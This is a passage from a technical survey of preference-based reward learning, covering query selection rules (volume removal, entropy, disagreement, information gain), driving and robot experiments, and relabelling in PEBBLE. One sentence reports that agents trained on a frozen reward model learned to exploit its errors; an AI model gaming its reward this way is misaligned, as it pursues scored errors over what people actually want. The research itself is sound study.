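| (0, −1) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Volume removed | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the shortcut factor min(1, e<sup>w·d</sup>), the question about speed alone removes about 0.22 of the volume, because its answer is evidence against only one of the four weight vectors. The question that varies both features removes about 0.43, because its answer is evidence against two of them. An answer of B would remove the same amounts, since the four weight vectors are symmetric. The program would therefore select the question that varies both features.

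With the exact logistic factor, both questions remove half the volume, so the program scores them equally. Each answer removes a volume equal to the predicted probability of the other answer. The smaller of the two volumes therefore cannot exceed one half, and it reaches one half whenever the two answers are predicted to be equally likely. A question that shows the same trajectory twice removes nothing under the shortcut, but with the exact factor it reaches this maximum. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*.

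### What the convergence bound guarantees

The method is greedy: it picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Sadigh et al. prove that it can remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy while asking at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, when ε is 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so if the best strategy could remove a certain volume with 10 questions, the greedy method would remove at least 95% of that volume with about 30.

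The proof relies on diminishing returns, because a question removes, on average, no more volume when asked later than when asked earlier. Mathematicians had already shown that greedy choices come close to the best ones for problems with this property.

The guarantee holds only if people answer according to the logistic model and the program updates its distribution with the logistic factor, not the shortcut. It also does not cover errors from sampling or the search for a question. The search can stop at a local optimum, a question that no small change improves even though a very different one would be better. Sadigh warns that no strict claim about convergence is possible in general, both for these reasons and because the vehicle's dynamics may not allow any very informative question. The guarantee also concerns volume, not the accuracy of the weights. For example, a question that shows the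 same trajectory twice halves the volume under the logistic factor but leaves the relative probabilities of all weight vectors unchanged.

### Driving experiments with a simulated teacher

To test the method, Sadigh et al. picked a set of true weights and had a simulated teacher use them to compare trajectories. They measured success by the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights in the program's distribution, averaged over that distribution. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when all the probability lies in the direction of the true weights.

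One baseline picked a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current distribution and showed the best trajectory for each, without actively choosing the question. This is a reasonable method, and harder to beat than showing two random trajectories. Another baseline chose its questions by volume but searched a fixed set of sampled questions instead of computing new ones.

After 200 questions, the full method's distribution over weights had settled close to the true weights. The method learned weights significantly closer to the true ones than either baseline did, with a test statistic of 122.4 against the passive baseline and 35.4 against the fixed set, each with 1,999 degrees of freedom. The results are probably less certain than these figures suggest. The degrees of freedom imply 2,000 paired measurements, but many of these may come from successive questions in the same run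 and would not be independent.

In a further test, Sadigh et al. let the program ask about any combination of feature differences, without having to find trajectories that produced it. Choosing questions actively still helped, but computing them was no longer better than searching a fixed set. There are only five feature differences, so a sampled set covers the possibilities well, and searching a list can't get stuck in a local optimum. The space of real trajectories has many more dimensions, and a sampled set leaves most of it out. The advantage of computing questions therefore depends on how hard it is to find physically possible behaviour with the desired features.

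### Ten questions to real people

In the user study, each participant answered 10 questions. The program started from a reference distribution rather than a uniform one and adjusted it to each person. Participants then rated trajectories on a seven-point scale. One trajectory was the best under the learned weights, another under slightly altered weights, and a third under heavily altered weights. The heavily altered weights tested whether the learned weights were better than clearly different ones, and the slightly altered weights tested whether small changes could improve on them.

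Participants preferred the trajectory from the learned weights. However, the weights learned for most of them were very similar, and Sadigh concedes that the study does not show that people can use the method to personalise a car. She attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, because ten answers can shift it only a limited amount. The study did not test other kinds of questions, so the evidence that computed questions are more efficient comes entirely from the simulated teacher.

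Hand-built features can limit personalisation. The speed feature, for example, is the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. Changing its weight changes how much driving at the limit matters, but no weight makes 10% below the limit the preferred speed. A cautious driver could express that preference only indirectly, through the other features.

### How the method differs from training on video clips

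Once the program of Sadigh and colleagues has learned the weights, it plans by searching for the actions that give the highest reward in the current situation, instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. It can do this because it has the equations of motion and can calculate in advance what each action will do. The method of Christiano and colleagues needed only a simulator it could run, so it could handle Atari games, for which nobody had supplied such equations.

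Planning also means that the questions don't depend on what the agent has learned to do. The planner can produce an overtaking manoeuvre for the first question, whereas the agent of Christiano and colleagues has to learn to approach the car in front before anyone can judge how it overtakes. However, the video-clip method needs no list of features, and Hopper's backflip would be hard to express as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance.

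Sadigh et al. asked each person 10 questions and the simulated teacher 200, while Christiano et al. used 700 human comparisons for each robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. Much of the difference arises because the designer in Sadigh et al. writes the reward's features, leaving only their weights to be learned. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, which is just enough to place each of five weights in one of four ranges if every answer is correct and halves the remaining possibilities. Nobody tested the two methods on the same task, so the counts do not show how many comparisons computed questions would save if the reward were a neural network.

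Each question also takes longer to produce. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that the person has to wait while the program draws new samples and solves the optimisation, and they propose computing questions in batches to shorten the wait.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum can represent only preferences that rise or fall steadily with each feature. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Different people rank the targets differently, and to represent every possible ranking, a weighted sum would need several features, such as the distance to each target. A reward that could be any smooth function would need only two features, the shot's speed and angle.

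They therefore model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. The similarity of two trajectories falls off with the squared distance between their features:

$$k(\Psi_i, \Psi_j) = e^{-\theta \lVert \Psi_i - \Psi_j \rVert^2}$$

Ψ is a trajectory's features, and θ determines how quickly the similarity fades. If a person prefers a gentle shot to the left, the estimated reward also rises for other shots with nearly the same speed and angle. The estimate remains uncertain for shots unlike any in the questions so far. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so Bıyık and colleagues set the reward to 0 at one arbitrary point, which changes the formula above slightly. They also replace the logistic curve in the answer model with the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which has a similar shape.

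In simulation, they tested the approach on the driving task and on a robot that tosses an object into baskets. The true rewards were random linear or quadratic functions of the features, and they ran each experiment five times. They report that the Gaussian process could express more than a linear reward and that it learned faster from chosen questions than from random ones. The simulated teacher's errors followed the pattern the learner assumed, but a user study with the mini-golf robot also gave encouraging results.

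The method still needs a person to design the features, and it can use only a few because the calculations otherwise become too heavy. To save time in the simulations, the program chose its questions from a ready-made set of trajectories instead of computing them. It ranked these questions by information gain, which does not favour showing the same trajectory twice.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, kept the weighted sum but added one feature computed by a neural network. They asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each about the driving task, using 70 answers to train the network and 30 to select the best versions. They tested how well the reward predicted each driver's answers to 75 new questions. The extra feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers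 the hand-built features already predicted best. This supports Sadigh's suspicion that her features were too crude to tell drivers apart, but the improvement took ten times as many questions per person as her study used.

Katz and colleagues also changed how the program composes questions, because searching for the most informative question could produce absurd ones. In one, the person had to choose between a car that repeatedly crashed into the other vehicle and a car that left the road and began to reverse. They instead chose two plausible but clearly different weight vectors and showed the best trajectory for each. This is close to Sadigh's passive baseline. Each answer provides somewhat less information, but the trajectories show behaviour that a person might want.

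*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) drops the designed features and uses a neural network for the whole reward. Its program still computes behaviour for people to judge, but they label it with rewards instead of comparing pairs. Ideally, the program would choose what to show by the expected value of the information, but this is impossible to calculate in complex environments, so it produces four types of hypothetical behaviour instead. Questions can therefore be computed without a weighted sum, but the rules for choosing them are rougher.

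### Asking which feature mattered

Basu and colleagues keep the hand-built features but try to learn more from each question. After picking a trajectory, the person also says which feature was most responsible for the choice. For example, someone who prefers the trajectory that is both slower and further from the other car can say that distance was the reason.

The model assumes that people tend to name the feature whose weight, multiplied by the difference between the trajectories on that feature, is largest:

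$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_f\, |\delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, w_i\, |\delta_i|}}$$

The parameter β represents how reliably they do so. As written, the formula makes sense only when the weights are positive, because a feature the person strongly dislikes would have a large negative weight and the model would predict that they almost never name it. The program multiplies the probability of the feature they named by the probability of their answer to the comparison, and updates its distribution as before.

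In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, the combined questions led to better estimates of the weights than comparisons alone, both with perfect answers and with realistic errors. Basu and colleagues estimated the errors from a small pilot study, in which people unexpectedly made the comparisons more accurately when the program also asked for a feature. By these estimates, if two trajectories differ in reward by 0.5, people choose the better one about 94% of the time with the extra question and 69% without it, possibly because the program then selects pairs that differ in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

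The main study had 10 participants, all students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 questions of each type, and the program learned a separate reward from each set. In 10 new situations, the participants chose the trajectory based on the reward learned from the combined questions 74% of the time. A combined question requires two answers, so part of the gain may come from the additional input.

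Allowing people to answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped in simulation. After 40 questions, the probability that the program assigned to one set of true weights rose from 0.012 to 0.016. When the program also considered likely "I don't know" answers in choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they suspect that the volume criterion works badly with this more detailed model of the person. Their approach also requires features that an ordinary user can understand, which rules out most features that a neural network learns.

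### Computed questions on robots since 2025

Recent work applies the idea to the controllers of robots and other machines, which often have only a few numbers to set. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) includes an experiment on the gains of a wheeled robot's controller, the numbers that determine how strongly it corrects deviations from a planned path. Computing questions in the continuous space of gains reduced the tracking error fastest in every experiment. Choosing questions from a sampled set came close in some cases, and random questions did worst. This agrees with Sadigh's result but also suggests that a sampled set may be good enough when there are few numbers to learn.

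*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) learns the objective of a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. For each question, the program picks a starting state far from those it has already tried. It runs the latest controller and a randomly chosen earlier one from that state, and the person compares the two trajectories. The method plans with a known model, as in Sadigh et al. (2017), and asks about the current learner's own behavior, as in Christiano et al. (2017). If the learning succeeds, the person should increasingly prefer the latest controller's trajectory.

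## Choosing which behaviours to compare

Sadigh and colleagues could compute any trajectory that the vehicle's dynamics allowed. Systems with neural-network rewards usually choose from recordings instead. The agent produces far more clips than anyone can watch, so the program typically draws a pool of candidate pairs at random, scores each pair, and shows the person the pairs with the highest scores.

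### What an answer is worth

The ideal score for a question is its expected value of information, meaning how much the agent would improve, on average, if the person answered it. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) explain in *PEBBLE* that this value is intractable because it involves an average over every trajectory the updated policy could produce.

To evaluate one candidate pair, the program would have to assume that the person chose clip A, refit the reward model, retrain the policy and measure the improvement. It would then repeat this for clip B and weight the two results by how likely each answer is. Christiano and colleagues draw ten candidate pairs for every pair they show, so choosing 700 comparisons for one agent this way would take about 14,000 extra training runs, two for each of about 7,000 candidates. The program also does not know the true reward, so it would have to measure each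 improvement under many plausible rewards.

It is easier to estimate how much an answer would change the reward model, so practical rules do that instead. This is only a proxy for the ideal, because a change in the reward model does not always change what the agent does.

### Scoring pairs by the reward model's predictions

**Uniform sampling** picks pairs at random. It takes almost no computation and needs no reward model, so it is the natural choice at the start of training, when a reward model's predictions would be meaningless.

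**Entropy sampling** picks the pairs whose answer the reward model finds hardest to predict. If p is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. The rule needs only one prediction per candidate, from one reward model.

**Disagreement sampling** needs an ensemble of reward models. Each model predicts the human's answer for each pair of behaviours, and the program picks the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance. Training several models takes more compute than training one, but many systems already do so to average their rewards.

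**Information gain** measures how much the answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about which reward is right. With M reward models, or M samples of the weights, it is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here p̄ is the average of the predictions p<sub>m</sub>. The first term is the total uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's reward were known, because people do not always answer close questions the same way. The difference is how much the answer is expected to reveal about the reward.

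Suppose three reward models give the following probabilities that a person prefers the first clip in each pair:

| Pair | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 bit | 0.107 | 0.35 bit |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 bit | 0.027 | 0.08 bit |
| D | 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.44 bit | 0.013 | 0.11 bit |

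For pair A, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The three separate predictions have entropies of 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, or 0.65 on average, so the information gain is 0.35 bits. For pair B, every model predicts 0.5, so the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both 1 bit, and the information gain is 0.

The entropy of the average therefore cannot distinguish A from B, although only an answer about A would favour one model over another. A program that used disagreement or information gain would choose A. Entropy sampling would do worse if the program had only the first model. Pair A would then have an entropy of 0.47 bits and pair B 1 bit, so the program would ask about B.

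Disagreement and information gain can also rank pairs differently. Pair C has twice the variance of pair D but a smaller information gain. Two of the models assign almost no probability to the person preferring the first clip in D, so that answer would be strong evidence against them. Variance does not reflect this, because a gap between 0.01 and 0.25 counts the same as any other gap of that size.

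Information gain also depends on the assumed model of human error. Pair B has no value under this measure because the person is expected to answer at random. A simulated teacher that never errs would pick the better clip however small the difference, so the program would learn something from the answer. Tests with a perfect teacher may therefore make entropy sampling look better than it would be with people.

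### Why volume removal can favour near-identical trajectories

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot that reaches for a plate at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. The robot could ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A perfectly accurate answer would rule out half the range of speeds the person might want, but nobody can see the difference between the two.

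Their objection concerns volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used to compute questions. If p̄ is the average predicted probability of one answer, the expected volume removed is

$$1 - \bar p^{\,2} - (1-\bar p)^2$$

The score peaks at one half when p̄ is 0.5, which is why an empty question, one that shows the same trajectory twice, reaches the maximum. (The printed proof squares each prediction before averaging, which is a slightly different quantity, but the conclusion holds for both.)

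An empty question often scores higher than a good one, because the average prediction for two clearly different trajectories is seldom exactly 0.5, the value at which the questions would tie. An average of 0.48, for example, gives a score of 0.4992, which is lower than the score of a near-identical pair. For questions with two answers, this score ranks candidates in the same order as the entropy of the average prediction, so both rules share the weakness seen with pair B.

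The proof requires only that the probabilities of the answers add up to 1 and that identical trajectories have equal probabilities, so the problem arises with the normal curve in the Gaussian process method as well as with the logistic curve. The objection does not apply to the shortcut factor in Sadigh's dissertation, because its values for two identical trajectories add up to 2.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in earlier studies because the search for a question tends to stop at a local optimum before it finds the empty question. If a program uses the shortcut, a simpler explanation is that the empty question was never the best one.

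### Asking questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, which gives identical trajectories a score of 0, the lowest possible. Information gain favours questions whose answer the program cannot predict but the person can give confidently. It requires the same order of computation as volume removal. They also prove a similar guarantee for choosing one question at a time, if the questions come from a finite set and sampling errors are negligible.

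Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". The model for this answer has a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With δ set to 1, as in their simulations, the model gives "about equal" a 46% probability for identical trajectories and each of the other two answers 27%. The three answers are no longer equally likely, so a question that compares identical trajectories no longer gets the top score, even under volume removal.

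The program can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. One penalty that Bıyık and colleagues tried is low when the two trajectories differ mainly in a single feature, which should make them easier to compare. The program stops asking questions when every remaining question's penalty is larger than its information gain.

The simulations used 100 random sets of true weights on four tasks, including driving and a robot that tosses objects into baskets. The program chose each question from 500,000 random candidates. It learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks, whether or not the teacher could answer "about equal". The simulated teacher also made fewer mistakes on information gain's questions than on volume removal's, but only slightly fewer than on random ones.

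In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they were significantly less likely to say they could not tell the options apart with those questions, and they preferred the final trajectory learned from information gain. Bıyık and colleagues did not compare final trajectories on the Fetch robot.

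The study is good evidence that the choice of rule affects how people experience the questions. It is weaker evidence for information gain in general, because it compared information gain only with volume removal using the logistic model, which has the known defect. Participants did not answer random questions, which the simulations suggest are not much harder.

### Choosing several questions at once

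Programs often choose a batch of comparisons before refitting the reward model. In *B-Pref*, for example, an agent with a budget of 2,000 comparisons gets them in sessions of 200. A rule that scores each pair separately could fill a session with nearly identical pairs, such as 200 that show the same stumble, and the answers after the first few would add little information.

**Coverage sampling** chooses questions that are spread across the candidate pairs of clips. *B-Pref* joins the states in both clips of a pair into one list of numbers and measures the distance between pairs. It then picks questions one by one so that every candidate is as close as possible to a chosen question. With ten candidates per question, a session of 200 questions would need about 400,000 distances, and *B-Pref* reports that the method noticeably slows selection. The distance also depends on the order of the clips,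 so the same pair in reverse order counts as a different question.

Selecting for coverage alone ignores the reward model and may produce varied questions whose answers are already obvious. Hybrid rules first keep the most uncertain candidates, then choose a varied batch from them. Bıyık and colleagues note that batch methods designed for volume removal also work with information gain, because they require only a distribution over the weights and a rule for picking one question at a time.

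### Does choosing questions help?

Christiano and colleagues used a simulated teacher to compare choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them at random. Disagreement sampling, which they call "a crude approximation", did worse on some tasks. They published the results only as learning curves, without a number summarising the effect of selection.

Choosing clips by disagreement could do harm because it favours unusual behaviour. Reward models tend to disagree about clips unlike those they were trained on, and some of these show accidents that the agent will never repeat. A random sample contains more of what the agent usually does.

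Lee and colleagues compared uniform sampling, which chooses questions at random, with disagreement and entropy sampling, which choose them by uncertainty. On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk, both uncertainty-based rules did better than random choice over ten runs. Neither helped on Walker and Cheetah, which are simpler. Lee and colleagues say that Ibarz and colleagues had made similar observations. Perhaps random questions were already enough to learn the rewards for Walker and Cheetah, which would leave little for a better rule to improve.

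*B-Pref* tested more rules, again on Quadruped with ten runs each. Disagreement and entropy performed best, and coverage did no better than random questions. But all three PEBBLE researchers were among the four who worked on *B-Pref*, and both papers used the same robot and training method, so their results are closer to one finding than two.

*B-Pref* also counted ties, using a simulated teacher that calls two clips equal when their rewards are close. The rules based on uncertainty produced more ties than the others, which confirms that they tend to select close pairs. The agents trained with these rules still performed better, and the researchers suggest that uncertain pairs are informative enough to make up for the ties. People may also take longer to judge close pairs and make more mistakes on them.

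### When to ask

A program also needs a schedule for asking its questions over the training run. Christiano and colleagues asked more questions early and fewer later. *B-Pref* compared this decreasing schedule with a constant one and an increasing one, keeping the total number of questions the same. The decreasing schedule's first session had twice as many questions as the constant schedule's, and the increasing schedule's had half as many.

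In most environments neither pattern brought a big gain, and the researchers describe both as less effective than the constant schedule, so a constant schedule is a reasonable starting point. However, the test covered only a narrow range of schedules, and its agents had practised moving in varied ways before the first question, which made early clips more informative than those of an untrained policy. The result does not contradict Christiano and colleagues' finding that asking every question at the start works badly.

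### Uncertainty that does not affect behaviour

Even with an exact measure of information gain, the program can ask questions that do not matter. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) argues that uncertainty about the reward's parameters is the wrong target, because different parameters can lead to the same behaviour.

The scale of the reward is a simple example. Suppose the program has narrowed the weights down to two possibilities, one twice the other, so the best trajectory is the same under both. For a pair whose rewards differ by 1 under the smaller weights, the predicted probabilities that the person prefers the higher-reward trajectory are 0.73 and 0.88, and asking about the pair gains about 0.03 bits of information. A program that maximises information gain would keep asking such questions to learn how reliably the person answers, even though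 their expected value of information for the agent's behaviour is 0.

Measuring disagreement in predictions avoids part of this waste, since two neural networks with different weights may predict the same answers. It does not help if the networks disagree only about behaviour they all score badly, because the agent would avoid that behaviour anyway. Knowing more about that behaviour could still be useful if someone later used the reward for a different robot or environment, where the bad options might be the only ones available.

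Hu and colleagues, in *Query-Policy Misalignment*, address a related mismatch by sampling clips near the current policy. A replay buffer may hold many hours of behaviour from early in training. Once a four-legged robot has learned to walk, the greatest disagreement may be about strange ways in which it no longer falls. Drawing clips only from recent rollouts focuses the questions on what the agent does now and requires no extra computation. Christiano and colleagues had already taken their clips from the latest rollouts.

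Asking only about recent behaviour has a drawback when the agent learns off-policy. The agent continues to train on old experience, and the reward model has to score that experience whether or not anyone has answered questions about it. Mistakes in those scores may therefore persist.

### Bayesian preference inference and UBP2

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model rather than an ensemble. After training the model, they measure how quickly its loss rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. Where the loss hardly rises, the data leave the weights uncertain. This technique, the Laplace approximation, gives a normal distribution over the weights. The calculation would be far too large for a whole language model, so they apply it only to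 the final layer, which has about 512 parameters.

To compose a question about text, the program draws one plausible set of weights from this distribution and picks the response that scores best under it. It then picks a second response according to a setting α. When α is 1, the program favours responses with high scores. When α is 0, it favours the response for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain. Values in between mix the two criteria.

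Cercola and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 70 million parameters. Another reward model stood in for the human annotators, and the baseline picked its two responses at random. The figures below are the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would give about 0.5:

| Comparisons | Runs | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, lowest to highest over five values of α |
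|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 0.561 | 0.577 to 0.597 |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.549 | 0.587 to 0.635 |

Every value of α did better than random pairs in both tests, which is stronger evidence than the best result alone. The size of the gain is uncertain because the larger test was run only once, and its baseline was slightly less accurate than the baseline with fewer comparisons. The best result in the larger test came from α = 1, which ignores the most uncertain rivals. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the model has more data. They measured only the reward model, so the test does not show whether a language model trained on it would give better responses.

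They also tested their method against a Gaussian process on finding the lowest point of a standard mathematical function from comparisons alone. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, whereas their method completed all 4,000. A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, which helps explain why it suits small problems better.

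Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use uncertainty to decide both what the agent does and what the program asks. This matters because a program that chooses from recordings can ask only about behaviour that the agent has produced. Their agent learns a model of its environment and plans by imagining sequences of actions. It gives each imagined sequence the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\hat r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\hat q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

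Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and q̂ is the predicted value after the planning horizon H. The σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment's dynamics and the value, and the program adjusts their weights λ during training. The agent therefore tries behaviour with a high predicted return or high uncertainty.

The program chooses questions by ranking pairs of clips from the whole replay buffer, preferring those with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. This is closer to ranking by expected value of information, because the answer is more likely to concern something the agent would actually do. It also avoids many questions about old failures without excluding old clips altogether.

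Nabail and colleagues used simulated answers to the system's questions to test it on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. Its success rate, averaged over training and across tasks, was 76.1%. Two earlier methods that do not plan with a model of the environment reached 60.8% and 61.6%. A version of the new system that did not use uncertainty to plan or choose questions reached 62.6%.

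Comparing UBP2 with the earlier methods cannot isolate the effect of choosing questions, because they differ in too many other ways. A more direct test is to switch off only the question-selection rule, which lowered the average success rate to 69.3% and reduced success on all ten tasks. Removing reward uncertainty from the planning score lowered the average only to 75.5%. On several tasks, however, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and Nabail and colleagues tuned the planning horizon separately for each task.

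They also replaced their rule with disagreement and entropy sampling on some of the harder tasks, and both did worse. With entropy sampling, the average success rate at opening a door was 0.1%, compared with 70.7% for the full system. Entropy had been one of the two best rules on Quadruped, so a rule that works well on one robot may fail almost completely on another.

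## Training the policy while the reward model changes

Refitting the reward model to new answers can change the score it gives the same behaviour, which makes the reward non-stationary. This is a problem for most reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume a fixed reward. After a refit, the scores stored with the agent's past experience are outdated, and the policy may have settled on behaviour that the new model scores badly.

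A settled policy recovers slowly because the agent learns only from actions it tries. A four-legged robot that has learned to lunge forward at nearly every step rarely produces the steady walk that the new model would score highly. The adjusted entropy bonus and the initial comparisons of Christiano and colleagues reduce this risk. Freezing the reward model would avoid both problems, but Ibarz and colleagues found that agents sometimes learned to exploit a frozen model's errors.

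### Why the first methods discarded old experience

On-policy algorithms such as TRPO and A2C avoid outdated scores because the current reward model has just scored every rollout they learn from. Christiano and colleagues could therefore change the reward throughout training without special precautions for old data.

An agent trained on-policy needs much more experience, however. A rollout also records how the environment works, such as where the robot ended up after a push. Those facts stay true when the reward changes, but an on-policy algorithm discards them along with the scores. Lee and colleagues argue that this waste also increases the human effort required. A policy that improves slowly keeps producing similar clips, so each new set of answers probably adds less information.

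### How an outdated score distorts the value estimate

Off-policy algorithms usually learn a Q-function, a neural network that estimates the total discounted reward from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. For each step in the replay buffer, training moves this estimate towards the target

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here r is the stored reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

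Suppose the four-legged robot can lunge or take a steady step from the same position. The reward model gave the lunge 0.8 when the robot first tried it. People then preferred clips without lunges, and the refitted model gives it −0.4. The steady step scores 0.2 under both models. Let γ be 0.99 and the value of the next state be 10 in every case:

| Action | Old score | New score | Target with old score | Target with new score |
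|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 0.8 | −0.4 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| Steady step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

With the old score, the lunge is still valued above the steady step, so the policy keeps lunging even though the reward model has learned that people dislike it. New experience corrects this only gradually. If the buffer holds three lunges with the old score and one with the new score, the average target is 10.4, still higher than the steady step's 10.1. The error also spreads to earlier states, because their targets include the value of the states that follow. Ten steps before the lunge, an error of 1.2 adds about 1.1 to the estimate.

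Old scores can distort the estimate even if people's preferences have been consistent. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, so two successive reward models can predict the same answers while one scores every step 0.3 higher. If the buffer contains scores from both, some behaviour will look better only because of when the agent recorded it.

The remedy is relabelling, or scoring the stored steps again with the current reward model. In the example, the target for every stored lunge drops to 9.5 as soon as the program relabels the buffer. The Q-function still needs some training to fit the new targets, but they are now consistent.

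### Off-policy training before PEBBLE

Ibarz and colleagues combined off-policy learning with human comparisons in 2018, three years before Lee and colleagues introduced PEBBLE for the same purpose. The 2018 Atari agent stored past steps in its replay buffer without rewards, and computed the rewards with the current reward model whenever it drew a batch. The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time.

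This has the same effect as relabelling the buffer, and for this agent it required a similar amount of computation. The agent sampled 32 stored steps for every four it took in the environment, so it scored 800,000 steps between refits. Relabelling its full buffer once would have meant scoring a million.

Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores with those of Christiano and colleagues, who had used an on-policy algorithm. The agents below learned from a simulated teacher without demonstrations:

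| Game | Off-policy, 3,400 comparisons | On-policy, 3,300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 7,800 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 800 |

Neither approach is consistently better. The systems also differed in other ways, since Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model and chose clips at random. Still, the results show that reusing old experience does not guarantee a better agent for the same number of comparisons.

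Ibarz and colleagues also tried having the policy and the reward model share part of their networks, since both must learn to interpret the same screen images. This made training unstable, as did copying weights from the policy to the reward model.

### PEBBLE step by step

PEBBLE combines relabelling with a period of exploration before the first question. It works as follows:

1. **Explore.** The agent spends 10,000 steps trying to reach unfamiliar states, without any human input.
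2. **Ask and fit.** A person compares pairs of clips from the replay buffer, and the program fits three reward models to all the answers so far.
3. **Relabel.** The program scores every step in the buffer again, including those from the exploration period.
4. **Train.** The policy and Q-function learn from the buffer while the agent adds new experience to it. After a set number of steps, the program returns to step 2.

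The exploration period addresses a weakness of random policies. An untrained robot mostly twitches on the spot, so people have little to compare. PEBBLE instead rewards the agent for increasing its state entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its time over different states:

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\ln p(s)]$$

Here p(s) is how densely the agent's experience covers state s. This density is hard to calculate for a robot with many joints, so PEBBLE estimates it from distances. The reward for visiting a state is

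$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \ln \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where s<sup>k</sup> is the k-th nearest state in the replay buffer. If that neighbour is at a distance of 0.1, the reward is −2.3, and if it is at a distance of 1, the reward is 0. The agent therefore earns more in sparsely covered regions. As it fills a region with experience, the distances shrink and the reward there falls, which encourages it to move on.

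PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that maximises a weighted sum of the reward and the randomness of the policy's actions. This randomness should make the policy less likely to settle too early on behaviour that a later reward model scores poorly.

On the simulated walking and running robots, PEBBLE held a feedback session every 20,000 steps. Each robot had a budget of 1,400 comparisons. Walker and Cheetah used 140 per session, so their budgets ran out after 10 sessions, while Quadruped used 70 per session and ran out after 20. The exploration period was half as long as the interval between sessions and required no extra human time.

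### PEBBLE with a simulated teacher

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses a more recent on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). A simulated teacher that made no mistakes answered the questions, and they ran each setting ten times. PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons, and Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100.

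With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons. Comparing each method with its own underlying algorithm is fair because SAC and PPO would perform differently even if both were trained on the true reward.

However, PEBBLE also differed from Preference PPO by exploring before the first question and choosing questions by entropy instead of disagreement. Preference PPO performed better on Quadruped and Walker when Lee and colleagues added the exploration period. Part of PEBBLE's advantage therefore comes from better early clips, which an on-policy method can also use.

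A test on Quadruped with 1,400 comparisons separates the effects of relabelling and exploration more clearly. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and adding exploration made learning faster and the final policy better. This fits the worked example, but Lee and colleagues report the test for only one robot and show the results as learning curves. On the same robot, comparing longer clips worked better than comparing single steps, probably because a single step shows too little of what the robot is doing.

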